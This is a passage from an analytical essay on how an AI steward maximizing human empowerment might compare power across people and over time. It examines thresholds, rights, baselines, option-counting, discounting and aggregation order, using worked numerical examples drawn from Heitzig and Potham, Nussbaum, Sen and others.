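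A steward could still maximize a total among the actions that respect the floors and rights. Most student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a similar mixture, a high average with a guaranteed minimum.

### Enough power in every area of life

In *Creating Capabilities*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) argues that a just society must bring every citizen above an ample threshold of capability in ten areas: life, health, bodily integrity, thought and imagination, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, relationships with other people, contact with other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. A capability is a real opportunity. In Amartya Sen's example, someone fasting eats as little as someone starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

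Nussbaum does not allow a surplus in one area to make up for a shortage in another. Someone whose government suppresses their religion has a claim against it even if they are comfortable and well fed. A steward therefore can't apply her test with a single figure in bits. A thousand decorative lights with separate switches would give Tom 1,000 bits of empowerment, but he would still be below the threshold for bodily integrity if he couldn't lock his front door. The steward has to check each of n people against ten thresholds, and a single failure among those 10n checks fails the test.

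People must also be able to count on a capability, a point Nussbaum takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. She describes Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. They could have demanded the money back at any time. A later loan from a women's organization removed that risk. Vasanti's empowerment over the next few days might have been the same with either loan, so a short-term measure would miss the difference. (Options that exist only because a steward keeps permitting them are insecure in the same way.)

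Nussbaum mostly leaves open how to treat inequality above the threshold, but she thinks some capabilities are adequate only if everyone has them equally. Giving women half as many votes as men would be unjust no matter how much influence those votes carried, while housing may only need to be decent. She also leaves each nation to set the exact thresholds through its constitution and democratic process, so a steward that followed her would not set them itself.

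### Rights as limits on what anyone may do

Robert Nozick treated rights as constraints on action rather than as goals to promote. On this view, a steward may not violate Ann's right even to prevent two other people from suffering the same violation.

*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) describes a formal version of this idea. It represents society as a game form, which specifies who can act at each point, what they can do and what results, but not what anybody wants. At each point, every available action is either permissible or impermissible. If Ann has a right to practise the religion of her choice, it is permissible for her to practise any religion and impermissible for anyone else to punish her for her choice.

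Pattanaik and Xu point out that motives complicate this. Ann's employer may dismiss her for other reasons, but not for her religion, so a list of forbidden actions can't fully describe her right. A steward could check its own conduct by working out whether it would have treated Ann the same way if she had a different religion. It would still have to interpret what counts as a punishment. This kind of difficulty led Salge and Polani to prefer empowerment to written rules.

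For minimal rights, Heitzig and Potham cite Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996). In its framework, people have preferences about an outcome together with the procedure that produced it. Three people might therefore accept (2, 2, 2) if they had agreed to it but reject it if a steward had imposed it. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on how much power each person has.

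### No one worse off, but compared with what

Another test rules out any action that would leave someone with less power than they would have under some baseline. An action passes only if Eᵢ(action) ≥ Eᵢ(baseline) for every person i. In effect, the test applies Yang and colleagues' measure of bystander disempowerment to everyone and uses it as a limit.

Suppose a steward runs a van that can serve only one of two villages each day. Ann lives in the northern village and Ben in the southern one. Each can reach 8 places with the van (3 bits) and 2 places without it (1 bit). The steward sends the van north every day. If there were no steward, Ben would have the keys and keep the van in the south. A steward that acted at random would toss a coin each morning and announce the result, which would give Ann and Ben an average of 2 bits each.

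The steward is considering whether to alternate between the villages, which would also give each of them an average of 2 bits.

| Baseline | Ann's and Ben's bits under the baseline | Who loses if the van alternates | Who loses if it keeps going north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 3 and 1 | Ann, by 1 bit | Nobody |
| No steward | 1 and 3 | Ben, by 1 bit | Ben, by 2 bits |
| Random policy | 2 and 2 | Nobody | Ben, by 1 bit |

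The plan and its effects are the same in every row, but the loser is Ann, Ben or nobody, depending on the row. The test therefore depends on first judging what each person is entitled to expect, and measuring empowerment more accurately wouldn't settle that.

Each baseline also has a weakness. "No steward" could mean that nobody ever built one or that somebody switches it off today. If people come to depend on the steward, a sudden shutdown would leave them with very little power, so almost anything it did would pass the second version of the test. A random policy becomes a worse standard as the steward becomes more capable. Random control of a power grid, for example, would be a disaster, and nearly any plan would look good beside it. Yang and colleagues' experiments may already show a mild form of this problem, because an assistant that could freeze the bystander would sometimes do so even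 if it chose its actions at random.

### A constraint that protects the aggregate

Heitzig and Potham suggest a constraint that uses the present as its baseline. An AI system could help its current user in any way it liked, as long as each action was permissible, meaning that humanity's expected long-term power would not fall below today's level. In the simplest version, an action is permissible if

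expected Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ) ≤ 2^(−ηP₀) / (1 − γ)

Here P₀ is aggregate power now, and Pₜ is aggregate power t steps after the action's immediate result. The number γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less, and η (eta) sets how strongly the formula favours an even level of power over time. The right-hand side is what the left-hand side would be if aggregate power stayed at today's level for ever.

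The constraint protects only the inequality-averse total, P, not the individuals in it. In the earlier example, Tom loses his last choice so that Ann and Ben can each go from two options to five, and the total penalty falls from 1.5 to 1.4. If the change is permanent, with η = 1 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 1.4/0.01 = 140. This is below the limit of 150, so the constraint permits the action even though Tom never gets to choose anything again.

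An alternative version of their formula calculates each person's long-term power before combining the results. A steward could apply the constraint to each person's figure, which would protect Tom. Heitzig and Potham do not propose this, and separate constraints would be much harder to satisfy. They warn that even limits on the aggregate may be impossible to meet. If a drought will reduce everyone's power whatever the steward does, no action is permissible.

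The baseline also moves. After the drought, the steward would compare its actions with the new, lower level, so the constraint would not require it to restore what people had lost. Heitzig and Potham mention another possible constraint, that long-term power must never fall below its initial value. That would preserve the original standard, but the steward might be unable to meet it for years.

### Ceilings on some people's options

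The steward can use a threshold to determine what Tom must have, but not who must give something up to provide it. *Ecology and the Limits of Justice* (Holland 2008) proposes adding capability ceilings to Nussbaum's theory as a "friendly amendment". Holland argues that large-scale damage to ecosystems gives some people wealth and power while closing off the normal ways in which others could improve their lives. Her example is a 1993 cholera outbreak caused by the degradation of aquatic ecosystems.

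Sometimes the steward could calculate a ceiling directly from the thresholds. Suppose an aquifer supplies 10 units of water a day, and Maya shares it with four households that each need 1 unit. Her ceiling is then 6 units. It falls to 5 if another household moves in, although Maya has done nothing different. Unlike levelling down, this limit benefits someone, because the other households would otherwise go short.

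*The Capabilities Approach and Environmental Sustainability* grants ceilings some merit but recommends limiting the combinations of things that people do instead. Maya might be free to water an orchard or fill a swimming pool, but not both. This restricts her less than a ban on pools would. Two yes-or-no choices give her four combinations, or 2 bits. Forbidding only the combination of orchard and pool leaves three, or about 1.58 bits, while banning pools leaves two, or 1 bit. The same work reports that Nussbaum has criticized limits on consumption for imposing one idea of the good life. That objection is weaker when the limit exists only to keep other people above a threshold.

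### Fractal empowerment

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has sketched an ideal called fractal empowerment, in which more capable agents empower less capable ones, especially their own ancestors, partly by helping them develop the virtues they need to cooperate. It combines three ideas. First, virtues such as integrity and loyalty let weak agents join together without a stronger opponent dividing them. Second, a strong agent that wants to help a weak one should empower it rather than increase its welfare. Third, each generation, human or artificial, wants the next to treat it well, and so has a reason to support a norm of looking after its predecessors.

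Ngo prefers empowerment to welfare because it is harder to fake. A conqueror can promise to make people better off, and their welfare may not fall much at first, but they lose power immediately. This suggests that a steward could test each step by asking whether it would immediately leave the weaker party with less power, regardless of any promise to return that power later.

One critic replied that a conqueror can promise future empowerment just as easily, and that some temporary losses are legitimate, as when a country conscripts soldiers to resist an invasion. Ngo accepted that the defence is imperfect but thought such losses are seldom necessary and that a less disempowering alternative usually exists. Another critic worried about giving people dangerous options, since someone who can design a virus has more power now but may leave everyone with less later. The sketch does not settle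 how to weigh two weaker agents against each other, so it would not help the steward choose between Ann and Ben.

### When rights conflict with what everyone prefers

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even very limited rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. The usual example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of an indecent book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. As *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains, Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

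- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

If people decide for themselves what they read, then "nobody" must beat "Prude", because Prude prefers it, and "Lewd" must beat "nobody", because Lewd prefers it. But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so "Prude" must beat "Lewd", and every option loses to another. Sen's theorem shows more generally that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over even one pair of outcomes each.

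The theorem concerns preferences, so it doesn't apply directly to a steward that counts only bits, but a similar conflict can still arise. Suppose the steward could give everyone another bit by reading all their private letters. Doing so would violate the rights of anyone who hadn't agreed.

In one solution, set out in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura, 2007), Sen's conflict disappears if at least one person is "liberal", meaning that they ask others to ignore any of their own preferences that are incompatible with everyone having a say over their own affairs. If Lewd stops insisting on what Prude should read, the unanimous preference no longer counts and Lewd reads the book. But the steward can't be sure of finding such a person, and if it discounted Lewd's preference without Lewd asking it to, it would be deciding whose wishes matter and which ones.

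Another reply is that Sen misdescribed rights. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that his formulation often conflicts with our intuitions about rights. Pattanaik and Xu retell the paper's example, in which Ann and Ben each choose between a white shirt and a blue one. Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to differ from Ann. Neither knows the other's preferences, and both choose white to avoid the result they would like least. Ben would have preferred to wear blue beside Ann's white, so on Sen's definition the outcome can violate Ben's right, although nobody interfered with his choice.

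Treating a right as freedom to act fits empowerment better, since both concern what a person's own actions can do. But it doesn't remove the conflict. If Prude and Lewd each had a copy of the book, Lewd would read it and Prude would not, though both would prefer the reverse. A steward that respects rights would have to accept that outcome or let them make a deal.

### When not everyone can reach the floor

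Thresholds can also conflict. Nussbaum's example is poor parents who need their children's wages to survive and so keep them out of school. She calls this a tragic choice because every option wrongs someone, even if one is clearly better than the others. The state of Kerala resolved this conflict by offering flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the children's lost wages. India's Supreme Court later required all government schools to provide the meal.

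Kerala's success is a good reason to look for a third option before accepting a trade-off, but sometimes there isn't one yet and the steward must still decide. Suppose the threshold is 2 bits, Tom has 0, Ann and Ben have 1.5 each, and the steward can provide only one more bit. Splitting it between Ann and Ben brings both up to the threshold, while giving it to Tom brings nobody up to it but helps the person with the least. Either way, the total shortfall drops from 3 bits to 2. The threshold alone doesn't determine which option to choose, so the steward also needs a rule such as leximin or a sum for people below it.

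Nussbaum says thresholds should be "aspirational but not utopian", and where people can't reach one yet, the state should at least bring them closer. She also endorses starting with capabilities that open up others, as credit did for Vasanti. *How to Take Rights Seriously* (Long and Martinet, 2016) ranks whole combinations of floors and ceilings, which it treats as minimal rights for every generation. A society could then choose the best combination it can guarantee. These are sensible ways to handle scarcity, but they bring trade-offs back into a position that began by rejecting them. The trade-offs return only when setting the floors or when some people can't reach them.

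### Gridlock

A threshold lets the steward make trade-offs among people who are well above it. The no-one-worse-off test forbids those trade-offs, and in a large population it could block almost every plan. If a plan affects a thousand people and each has an independent 1% chance of losing some power, the chance that nobody loses any is about 1 in 23,000. Even an ordinary election would fail the test if the losing candidate ended up with less influence than before.

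The steward could apply the test to expected power instead, so that a small risk of loss is acceptable if the same person has a good enough chance of gaining. It could also compensate losers. If it lent Ann a bicycle on the days without the van and she could still reach her usual 8 places, alternating would harm nobody, even compared with the status quo. Some losses can't be remedied this way, such as losing an election for mayor, because there is only one office to fill.

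Ignoring small losses is riskier. A steward that disregarded any loss under 0.01 bits could take Tom's last bit in just over a hundred steps. To prevent this, it would have to limit his total loss over time, not just the loss from each decision.

### Protecting people who already have the most

If the status quo is the baseline, whoever has the most power now can veto any redistribution. The steward could never move from (8, 1, 0) to (7, 1, 1), because the first person would lose one bit, even if that person had stolen all 8.

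The simplest reply is to give thresholds priority. With a threshold of 1 bit, the steward would have to help the third person even at the first person's expense. Nozick had a different answer, since his theory allowed for correcting past injustices. A steward that followed his theory would need to know how people came by their power, which can't be learned from a measure of present options.

A threshold still leaves most inequality in place. The distribution (8, 1, 1) passes, and the person at 8, who has 256 options, could use them to influence where the threshold is set. Nussbaum's demand for equal political rights limits this danger, although money and expertise also bring influence. If (4, 3, 1) were also available, the steward could choose between the two using an inequality-averse total, which ranks (4, 3, 1) higher when ξ = 1.

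One advantage of the status quo as a baseline is that people can observe it. A steward that instead compared its plans with a world without a steward would have to rely on its own model of that world, and the people who lost out would have little means of checking the model.

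## Whether one person's options can be compared with another's

A rule that weighs Ann's gain against Ben's loss assumes that one bit of power means the same for both of them. Heitzig and Potham designed individual power partly to make this true. Utility is hard to compare between people because many different numerical scales fit the same preferences. Heitzig and Potham argue that the chance of attaining a goal avoids this problem because it has a natural range from 0 to 1. They are right about reliability, since a 90% chance of getting a door open is the same chance whoever wants it open. But a steward must also decide which goals to count and whether to count them equally, and its model of the world determines how much power each person appears to have.

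### What each rule has to compare

The rules require different kinds of comparison between people. The last column of the table shows how wrong the figures could be without changing the ranking. The values in this column follow from the formulas, assuming a population of fixed size.

| Rule | What the steward must compare | Errors that don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| No one worse off | Each person's power with their own baseline | Any distortion that keeps each person's own figures in order |
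| Maximin and leximin | Who has more power than whom | Any distortion that is the same for everyone and keeps the order |
| Sum rule | The sizes of different people's gains and losses | A fixed number of bits added to one person's figure in every outcome |
| Inequality-averse total | Both levels and sizes | The same number of bits added to everyone's figure |

A fixed error in one person's level, like the one in Maya's figure, can lead to the wrong choice under maximin but not under the sum rule. But an error that doubles all of Ben's figures distorts the sum rule too, because each of his gains and losses then counts twice.

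The no-one-worse-off test has the advantage of requiring no comparisons between people, though it tends to block almost every plan. The other rules do require such comparisons, and economics offers limited help in making them. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that Paul Samuelson's strict test for meaningful concepts left economists without an accepted language for information about utility beyond what people's choices reveal.

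### Counting options

One possible common unit is a single option. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank menus (sets of options from which someone can choose) by the freedom they offer, which is to count the options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the axioms:

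- All menus with just one option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

Comparing the menu {train, bus} with {car, bicycle} shows why these lead to counting. The train alone offers as much freedom as the car alone, so adding the bus to each makes {train, bus} equal to {car, bus}. The bus alone offers as much freedom as the bicycle alone, so adding the car to each makes {car, bus} equal to {car, bicycle}. Therefore {train, bus} equals {car, bicycle}, and similar steps work for any two menus of the same size. A larger menu offers more freedom than a smaller one because it contains a menu of the smaller size plus at least one more option.

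Foster finds that the result depends mostly on the first axiom. If adding a second option doesn't have to increase freedom, the only other possible ranking treats all menus as equally free. If removing a shared option may also change the comparison, the steward can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. In every case, the ranking still doesn't depend on what the options are.

Both measures of empowerment make a similar assumption. In a world without chance, someone with k options has log₂ k bits of empowerment, so ranking menus by bits gives the same order as counting their options. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom for individual power requires the measure to depend only on how many goals a person can attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are.

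Pattanaik and Xu's theorem ranks menus by their number of options, but it doesn't show how much more freedom one menu offers than another, because that number, its logarithm and its square all give the same ranking. A steward using the sum rule needs to know those differences, and even one using maximin must assume, beyond the theorem, that an option counts the same whoever has it.

The first axiom is also hard to believe. Suppose Ann can become a teacher or an engineer, while Ben can work the morning, afternoon or night shift at a quarry. Counting options gives Ann 1 bit and Ben about 1.6, although Ben's options are nearly identical and few people would want any of them. A fourth shift would raise his figure to 2 bits.

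Foster defends counting options only for cases where there is no information about their quality. A steward that deliberately ignores people's actual goals can still have such information. If it was trained on human writing, it would have plenty of evidence that most people see three shifts at one quarry as much the same job, and it would need a reason to ignore that evidence.

### Valuing options instead

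In *Freedom of Choice*, a 1987 lecture, Amartya Sen argues that any overall measure of capability requires valuing the different things a person can do or be and giving them weights. He calls this problem "inescapably evaluational".

Some comparisons between people's options are easy. Sen compares South Africa, which had an income of $2,340 per head in 1984 and a life expectancy of 54 years, with Sri Lanka, which had $360 and 70 years. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an early death, so one can say, without weighing this freedom against any other, that Sri Lankans had more of it.

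Whole menus of options are harder to compare than single options. Economists usually value a menu by its best option, but this gives the other options no value. If Ann is going to choose teaching, then by this measure she loses nothing when somebody closes engineering to her. Another method ranks one menu above another only if the first has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good. This method cannot rank Ann's menu against Ben's, because she has better jobs to choose from and he has more of them.

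A more promising method that Foster describes considers several preferences a person might have. It credits someone with an option if, under every one of those preferences, their menu contains something at least as good. Suppose each possible preference ranks teaching or engineering above all the quarry shifts. Ann then gets credit for all five jobs and Ben only for his three shifts, so Ann has more freedom. Giving Ben a fourth shift would raise both scores by one and leave the gap unchanged.

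The result depends on which preferences the steward allows. Suppose it adds one unusual preference that ranks every quarry shift above teaching and engineering. Ann's menu is then no longer at least as good as the shifts under every preference, so her score falls from five to two. Ben's stays at three, which makes him the freer of the two. These scores are calculated here from Foster's definition. If the steward allows every possible preference, the method is the same as counting options.

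A steward that values options must decide which preferences are reasonable enough to include. If it leaves out a preference for monastic life, closing the monasteries will appear to be no loss to anyone. Nussbaum would leave such decisions to a democratic process. That process could settle a list of basic capabilities, but hardly the value of every option open to millions of people, so the steward would have to judge the rest itself.

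### When a transfer makes people more equal

Valuing options also makes inequality harder to measure. For income, economists generally accept Dalton's transfer principle: moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided the two don't change places. To apply the principle to menus of options, one must first decide whose menu is more valuable.

Ok and Kranich (1995), in *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, study this problem for two people, or two social groups, with the same preferences. They assume that every option is desirable to some extent and that a menu is at least as good as any other menu whose options it contains. An equalizing transfer gives the poorer person an option that only the richer person had. Unlike with a transfer of money, the richer person keeps what is transferred. As with income, the transfer must not make the poorer person the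 richer one.

This works when the number of options determines who is richer. Suppose Ann can only become a doctor, while Ben can become a clerk or a driver. Ben is richer because he has two options and Ann has one. Letting Ann become a clerk gives both of them two options, and further transfers can give both of them all three.

Now suppose the number of options still comes first, but the quality of the best option breaks ties. Both people would rather be a doctor than a clerk, and a clerk than a driver. If Ann gains either of Ben's jobs, each has two options, but Ann's best option is better, so she becomes the richer. No transfer is allowed, so the two can never reach the equal distribution in which each could choose any of the three jobs. Ok and Kranich call this "very troubling" for a theory of unequal opportunity.

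Ok (1997), in *On opportunity inequality measurement*, shows that the problem is general. All the definitions of an equalizing transfer that the paper considers depend on how people rank menus. As a result, Dalton's principle essentially cannot be extended to menus unless the ranking depends only on the number of options. Anyone who wants to keep the principle therefore cannot use Sen's approach.

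Ok and Kranich recover much of the theory of income inequality by counting each person's options. One distribution is more equal than another exactly when a series of equalizing transfers turns the second into the first, or equivalently, when every inequality-averse measure of welfare ranks the first higher. But these transfers never take an option away from anyone. If Ann has {a} and Ben has {a, b, c}, their ordering can't compare this distribution with {a, b} for Ann and {b, c} for Ben, because Ben would lose option a. A simpler measure by Kranich, the difference between the two numbers of options, does rank the second distribution as more equal. But it doesn't measure whether the change is worth Ben's loss, which a steward would have to decide.

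Unless one thinks the transfer principle must hold for options as well as money, Ok's result is not a good argument for counting options. Someone who assigns values to options instead of counting them can reply that options differ in ways that money doesn't, so the principle was unlikely to apply to them. *Evaluating Allocations of Opportunities* (2022) takes another approach. It describes each social group's opportunities as probabilities of various outcomes, and ranks one allocation above another only if all inequality-averse valuations of a certain kind agree. A steward using this method would not have to pick one valuation, but could not rank two allocations when the valuations disagreed.

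### How the description changes the score

Another problem with counting options is that the count depends on how finely they are divided. Suppose Ann and Ben can each spend the evening at the cinema, at a football match, at the pool or at home. The steward's records list these as four goals for Ann. For Ben, they list four versions of each, such as four rows of seats at the cinema, and he can attain any of the 16. Ann therefore has 2 bits and Ben has 4, although Ann could choose a row too.

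The steward now considers a change that would give Ann four more ways to spend the evening and take away two of Ben's. The table shows the inequality-averse total penalty with ξ = 1, where a lower penalty is better. (The example and its figures are calculated here from Heitzig and Potham's formulas.)

| How the records list Ben's evenings | Ann's and Ben's bits before | After | Total penalty | Decision |
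|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 goals | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.63 | Reject |
| 16 goals | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | Falls from 0.31 to 0.25 | Approve |

Maximin gives the same two decisions. If the records had divided Ann's goals instead of Ben's, both rules would have approved the opposite change, from Ann to Ben.

The sum rule scores the situations before and after the change equally under either list, because dividing all of Ben's goals equally adds 2 bits to his figure both times. An uneven division can distort the result. Suppose the records list 13 cinema seats for Ben but only one version of each of his three other evenings, so that he still has 16 goals. If he can no longer go to the football match, he loses 0.09 bits, whereas with four goals he would have lost 0.42. Giving Ann a fifth kind of evening adds 0.32 bits. A steward using the sum rule would therefore take away Ben's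 football to give Ann her fifth evening if the records listed the seats, but not if they didn't.

A finer list can also reduce someone's individual power. Suppose the list distinguishes four equally likely kinds of weather for each of Ben's four evenings. He then has 16 goals but can attain each with a probability of only 1/4, so with ζ = 2 his power falls from 2 bits to 0, as it did with the coin tosses in the first section.

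### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals can distort the measure when it divides some goals into many more versions than others. They suggest dropping the separate list and treating every possible state of the world model as a goal. In the simplest case, where no two courses of events lead to the same state, this also makes power easier to compute, because the system no longer needs to add up results over a separate list.

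This would correct the example, because Ann and Ben share one world model. If the model distinguishes rows of seats, it does so for both of them, and each has 4 bits. Nobody could favour Ben by writing a longer list for him.

However, somebody still has to decide how much detail the model contains. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham rejected goals that consist of single states, partly because the resulting set would not behave well when someone refined the world model. Their 2026 paper lists the level of detail among the choices that could go wrong. For instance, a steward that learns its model mostly from office records may distinguish hundreds of kinds of document but only one kind of harvest. An office worker would then have more bits than an equally free farmer. It would be even less clear which distinctions to include when comparing species with different senses.

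The remedy also means giving up any attempt to value options. If every state is a goal, so is every pattern of the thousand decorative lights, and a person who controls the lights gains 1,000 bits. A steward could avoid this by leaving the lights out of its model, but that would require judging that they don't matter, and Sen says nobody can escape that kind of judgement.

### Disability, knowledge and adaptation

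Measures of power do have an important advantage over measures of resources or satisfaction. In Sen's example, two people have identical bicycles, but one is disabled and can't get about as easily. A measure of resources misses this difference. A measure of satisfaction may miss it too, if the disabled person has come to terms with the situation and takes pleasure in small things. A measure of individual power would detect it, because it counts getting across town as a possible goal whether or not the person still hopes to do it.

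Individual power depends on how the steward expects people to behave. Suppose Ann and Ben use the same panel of eight buttons, and Ben has a tremor. If Ann presses the button she intends 90% of the time, her power is log₂(8 × 0.9²), or about 2.7 bits. If Ben does so half the time, his is 1 bit. Ben's lower figure is useful because it gives the steward a reason to provide larger buttons. But it would be misleading if Ben reliably made his choices by telephone and the steward had only watched him use the panel.

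Lack of knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose four clinics are open but Ben wrongly believes that two have closed. He wouldn't go to those two even if he wanted to, so he has 1 bit while Ann, who knows about all four, has 2. Ben is worse placed than Ann, and Heitzig and Potham want the measure to reflect this so that the system will share information. The steward should tell him that all four clinics are open. If it doesn't identify the cause of his low figure, an inequality-averse rule may lead it to move resources from Ann to Ben when he needed only the correct information.

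In the 2025 version, the system assumes that people expect it to take the worst action its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage the system to make commitments, so some of the caution it predicts in people isn't meant to be realistic. Suppose Ben relies on a lift that the steward operates, while Ann takes the stairs. Until the steward commits to running the lift, its model may predict that Ben won't set out, and his power will appear lower than Ann's even if he would have trusted the lift. The assumption may be a good way to get commitments, but it makes the figures less reliable for comparing people.

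Adaptation can also enter through habit, because Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour allows people to act partly from habits and social norms. If custom has long kept women in a town from applying for certain jobs, the model may predict that a woman there wouldn't apply even if she wanted such a job. It would be right to count her as having less power than a man who would apply. But the same prediction makes her a poor candidate for help under the sum rule, because an extra opening adds bits only if she would use it.

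Suppose the steward can offer four new evening courses to either Ann or Ben, who each have four options now. It predicts that Ann would take any course she wanted, so her power would rise from 2 bits to 3. It predicts that Ben would never enrol, so his power would stay at 2 bits. It therefore offers the courses to Ann. If it is wrong about Ben, it won't find out, because he never receives the offer.

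## Power now against power later

If the steward gives Ann four evening courses this year, she may have more options for the rest of her life. The steward therefore has to compare power across times as well as across people. This is hard even when its choices don't affect who will exist, and we assume for now that they don't.

### The time formula

Heitzig and Potham first calculate aggregate power, P, for each moment and then combine the moments into long-term power:

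L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

γ discounts later steps and η favours paths on which power stays even over time, as in the constraint on humanity's long-term power. E averages over the futures the steward considers possible, and a larger ρ (rho) makes the steward avoid uncertain paths more strongly.

Each moment adds a penalty for lack of power, much as each person does in P. With η = 1 and no discounting, two steps at 2 bits have penalties of 1/4 each, or 0.5 in total. One step at 1 bit and another at 3 have penalties of 1/2 and 1/8, or 0.625 in total, so the steward prefers the even path although both total 4 bits. No axiom requires this preference, and the axioms for time would also allow a plain discounted sum of P. Heitzig and Potham choose the penalties because they want the steward to even out power over time.

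The right size for η is less clear. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham require it to be greater than 1, so that the steward prefers people taking turns being weak to everyone being weak at once. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 1 bit in one year and 2 bits in the other. If they take turns, their penalties add up to 0.75 each year (with ξ = 1). If both have 1 bit in the first year and 2 in the second, the penalties add up to 1 and then 0.5. The two paths tie at η = 1, and taking turns is slightly better at η = 1.1, the value in the 2025 experiment. The 2026 paper allows any η above 0, and at η = 0.5 the steward would prefer both people to be weak in the same year.

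### What a discount does

If γ is 0.99 per year, power a century from now has a weight of about 0.37, and power a millennium from now about 0.00004. The 2025 experiment also used 0.99, but per step in a small grid world. The length of a step matters a great deal, because if a steward took one step a day with the same factor, power a year away would have a weight of 0.026.

Small weights can hide enormous losses. Suppose everyone has 8 bits, ξ and η are both 1, and γ is 0.99 a year. If everyone permanently lost all choice a thousand years from now, the steward would count this as about as bad as everyone falling to 6.9 bits for a single year today. (This and the other figures in this section are calculated from the published formulas, unless the text gives another source.)

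Heitzig and Potham argue that their method of choosing actions still discourages disempowerment in the far future, because delaying all the consequences equally doesn't change the odds of the steward choosing one action over another. That is true only if nothing adds a penalty in the meantime, but every living person adds one at every step, and these nearer penalties far outweigh the distant difference. If two actions were identical except that one led to the disaster in a thousand years, the steward would choose the safe one only about 51% of the time, using the 2025 experiment's setting for how strongly it favours better actions.

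Higher discount rates give future wellbeing even less weight. *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2021) uses a rate of 5% a year to represent the short-term thinking common in politics. At that rate, wellbeing ten years away counts about 40% less than wellbeing now, and wellbeing 50 years away counts about a twelfth as much. The paper reports that most philosophers reject any such preference for earlier wellbeing, because even a very low rate would justify sacrificing millions of lives in the distant future to prevent one headache today. In 1928, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) compares such discounting to giving people less weight because of their race, gender or country.

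The time formula already accounts for two better reasons to discount money. Later generations may be richer, so another pound would do less for them, or a catastrophe may prevent them from receiving it. In the formula, another bit of power reduces the penalty less for people who have more power, and the average over possible futures includes catastrophes. Any further discounting by γ is therefore pure impatience. It comes from a single axiom, that moving power to an earlier step always improves the result. Heitzig and Potham treat this axiom as standard and don't argue for it.

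Individuals may be impatient about their own goals. The model uses a separate discount factor for this impatience, so a steward could respect Ann's wish to finish a course soon without giving her grandchildren less weight. *Intergenerational Equity with Individual Impatience in an OLG Model* (2013) makes the same separation for consumption. In the paper's economy, with produced capital and a renewable resource, treating generations equally leads to sustained growth even though individuals are impatient.

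### Whether to add up people or lifetimes first

In one society, Ann and Ben take turns, so that whenever one has 1 bit, the other has 2. In another, Ann always has 1 bit and Ben always has 2. At any moment, both societies contain one person with 1 bit and one with 2, so P is the same in both. A steward that combines people first and then time must therefore rank the two societies equally, whatever its parameters, even though Ann is permanently worse off than Ben in the second.

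Heitzig and Potham's alternative version reverses the order. It first applies the time formula to each person's life, then applies the inequality-averse total across lifetimes. The table shows the resulting penalties (lower is better) for two periods, with η = 1 and no discounting.

| Order of aggregation | Taking turns | Permanent underclass | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first, ξ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Tie |
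| Lifetimes first, ξρ = 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.71 | Permanent underclass |
| Lifetimes first, ξρ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Tie |
| Lifetimes first, ξρ = 2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | Taking turns |

Changing the order is not enough, because the steward prefers taking turns only if ξ times ρ is greater than 1. The 2025 paper set ξ to 1, and the steward can calculate long-term power step by step only if ρ is also 1, so the alternative order still produces a tie with those settings. Oddly, ρ is supposed to govern uncertainty, yet it affects the ranking of two societies in which nothing is uncertain.

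Heitzig and Potham give four mostly practical reasons for combining power across people first. The method gives a figure for humanity's power at each moment, which allows comparisons between generations, or between humanity and AI. That figure can serve as a reward for training a system, or in a constraint that stops aggregate power from declining. Finally, applied economists who study growth and climate usually combine across people first, while philosophers more often begin with lifetimes.

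None of these is a reason to think that a permanent underclass is as good as taking turns. A stronger reason is that combining lifetimes first also misses something. Suppose Ann and Ben both have 1 bit this year and 2 bits next year. Ignoring discounting, their lifetime totals are the same as if they had taken turns, with one having 1 bit while the other had 2, so the steward would be indifferent between these arrangements. But a year in which everyone is weak is more dangerous, because nobody is in a good position to object to what the steward does. A steward could calculate both scores and look more closely wherever they disagree.

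### Equal treatment in an endless future

The obvious way to treat generations equally is to set γ to 1. This would work in Heitzig and Potham's model because every possible history in it ends after a finite number of steps. Their constraint on long-term power would need a new limit, though, since the present one divides by 1 − γ, which would be zero. If the future had no end, the penalties would usually add up to infinity under every plan, and the steward couldn't rank the plans.

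A different formula wouldn't easily solve this. Suppose that odd-numbered generations have 1 bit and even-numbered ones have 2, forever. If generations 1, 5, 9 and so on had 2 bits instead, some generations would gain and none would lose, so the new future should be better. But both futures contain infinitely many generations with 1 bit and infinitely many with 2, so the second is the first in a different order. A rule that ignores order completely would have to rank them equally.

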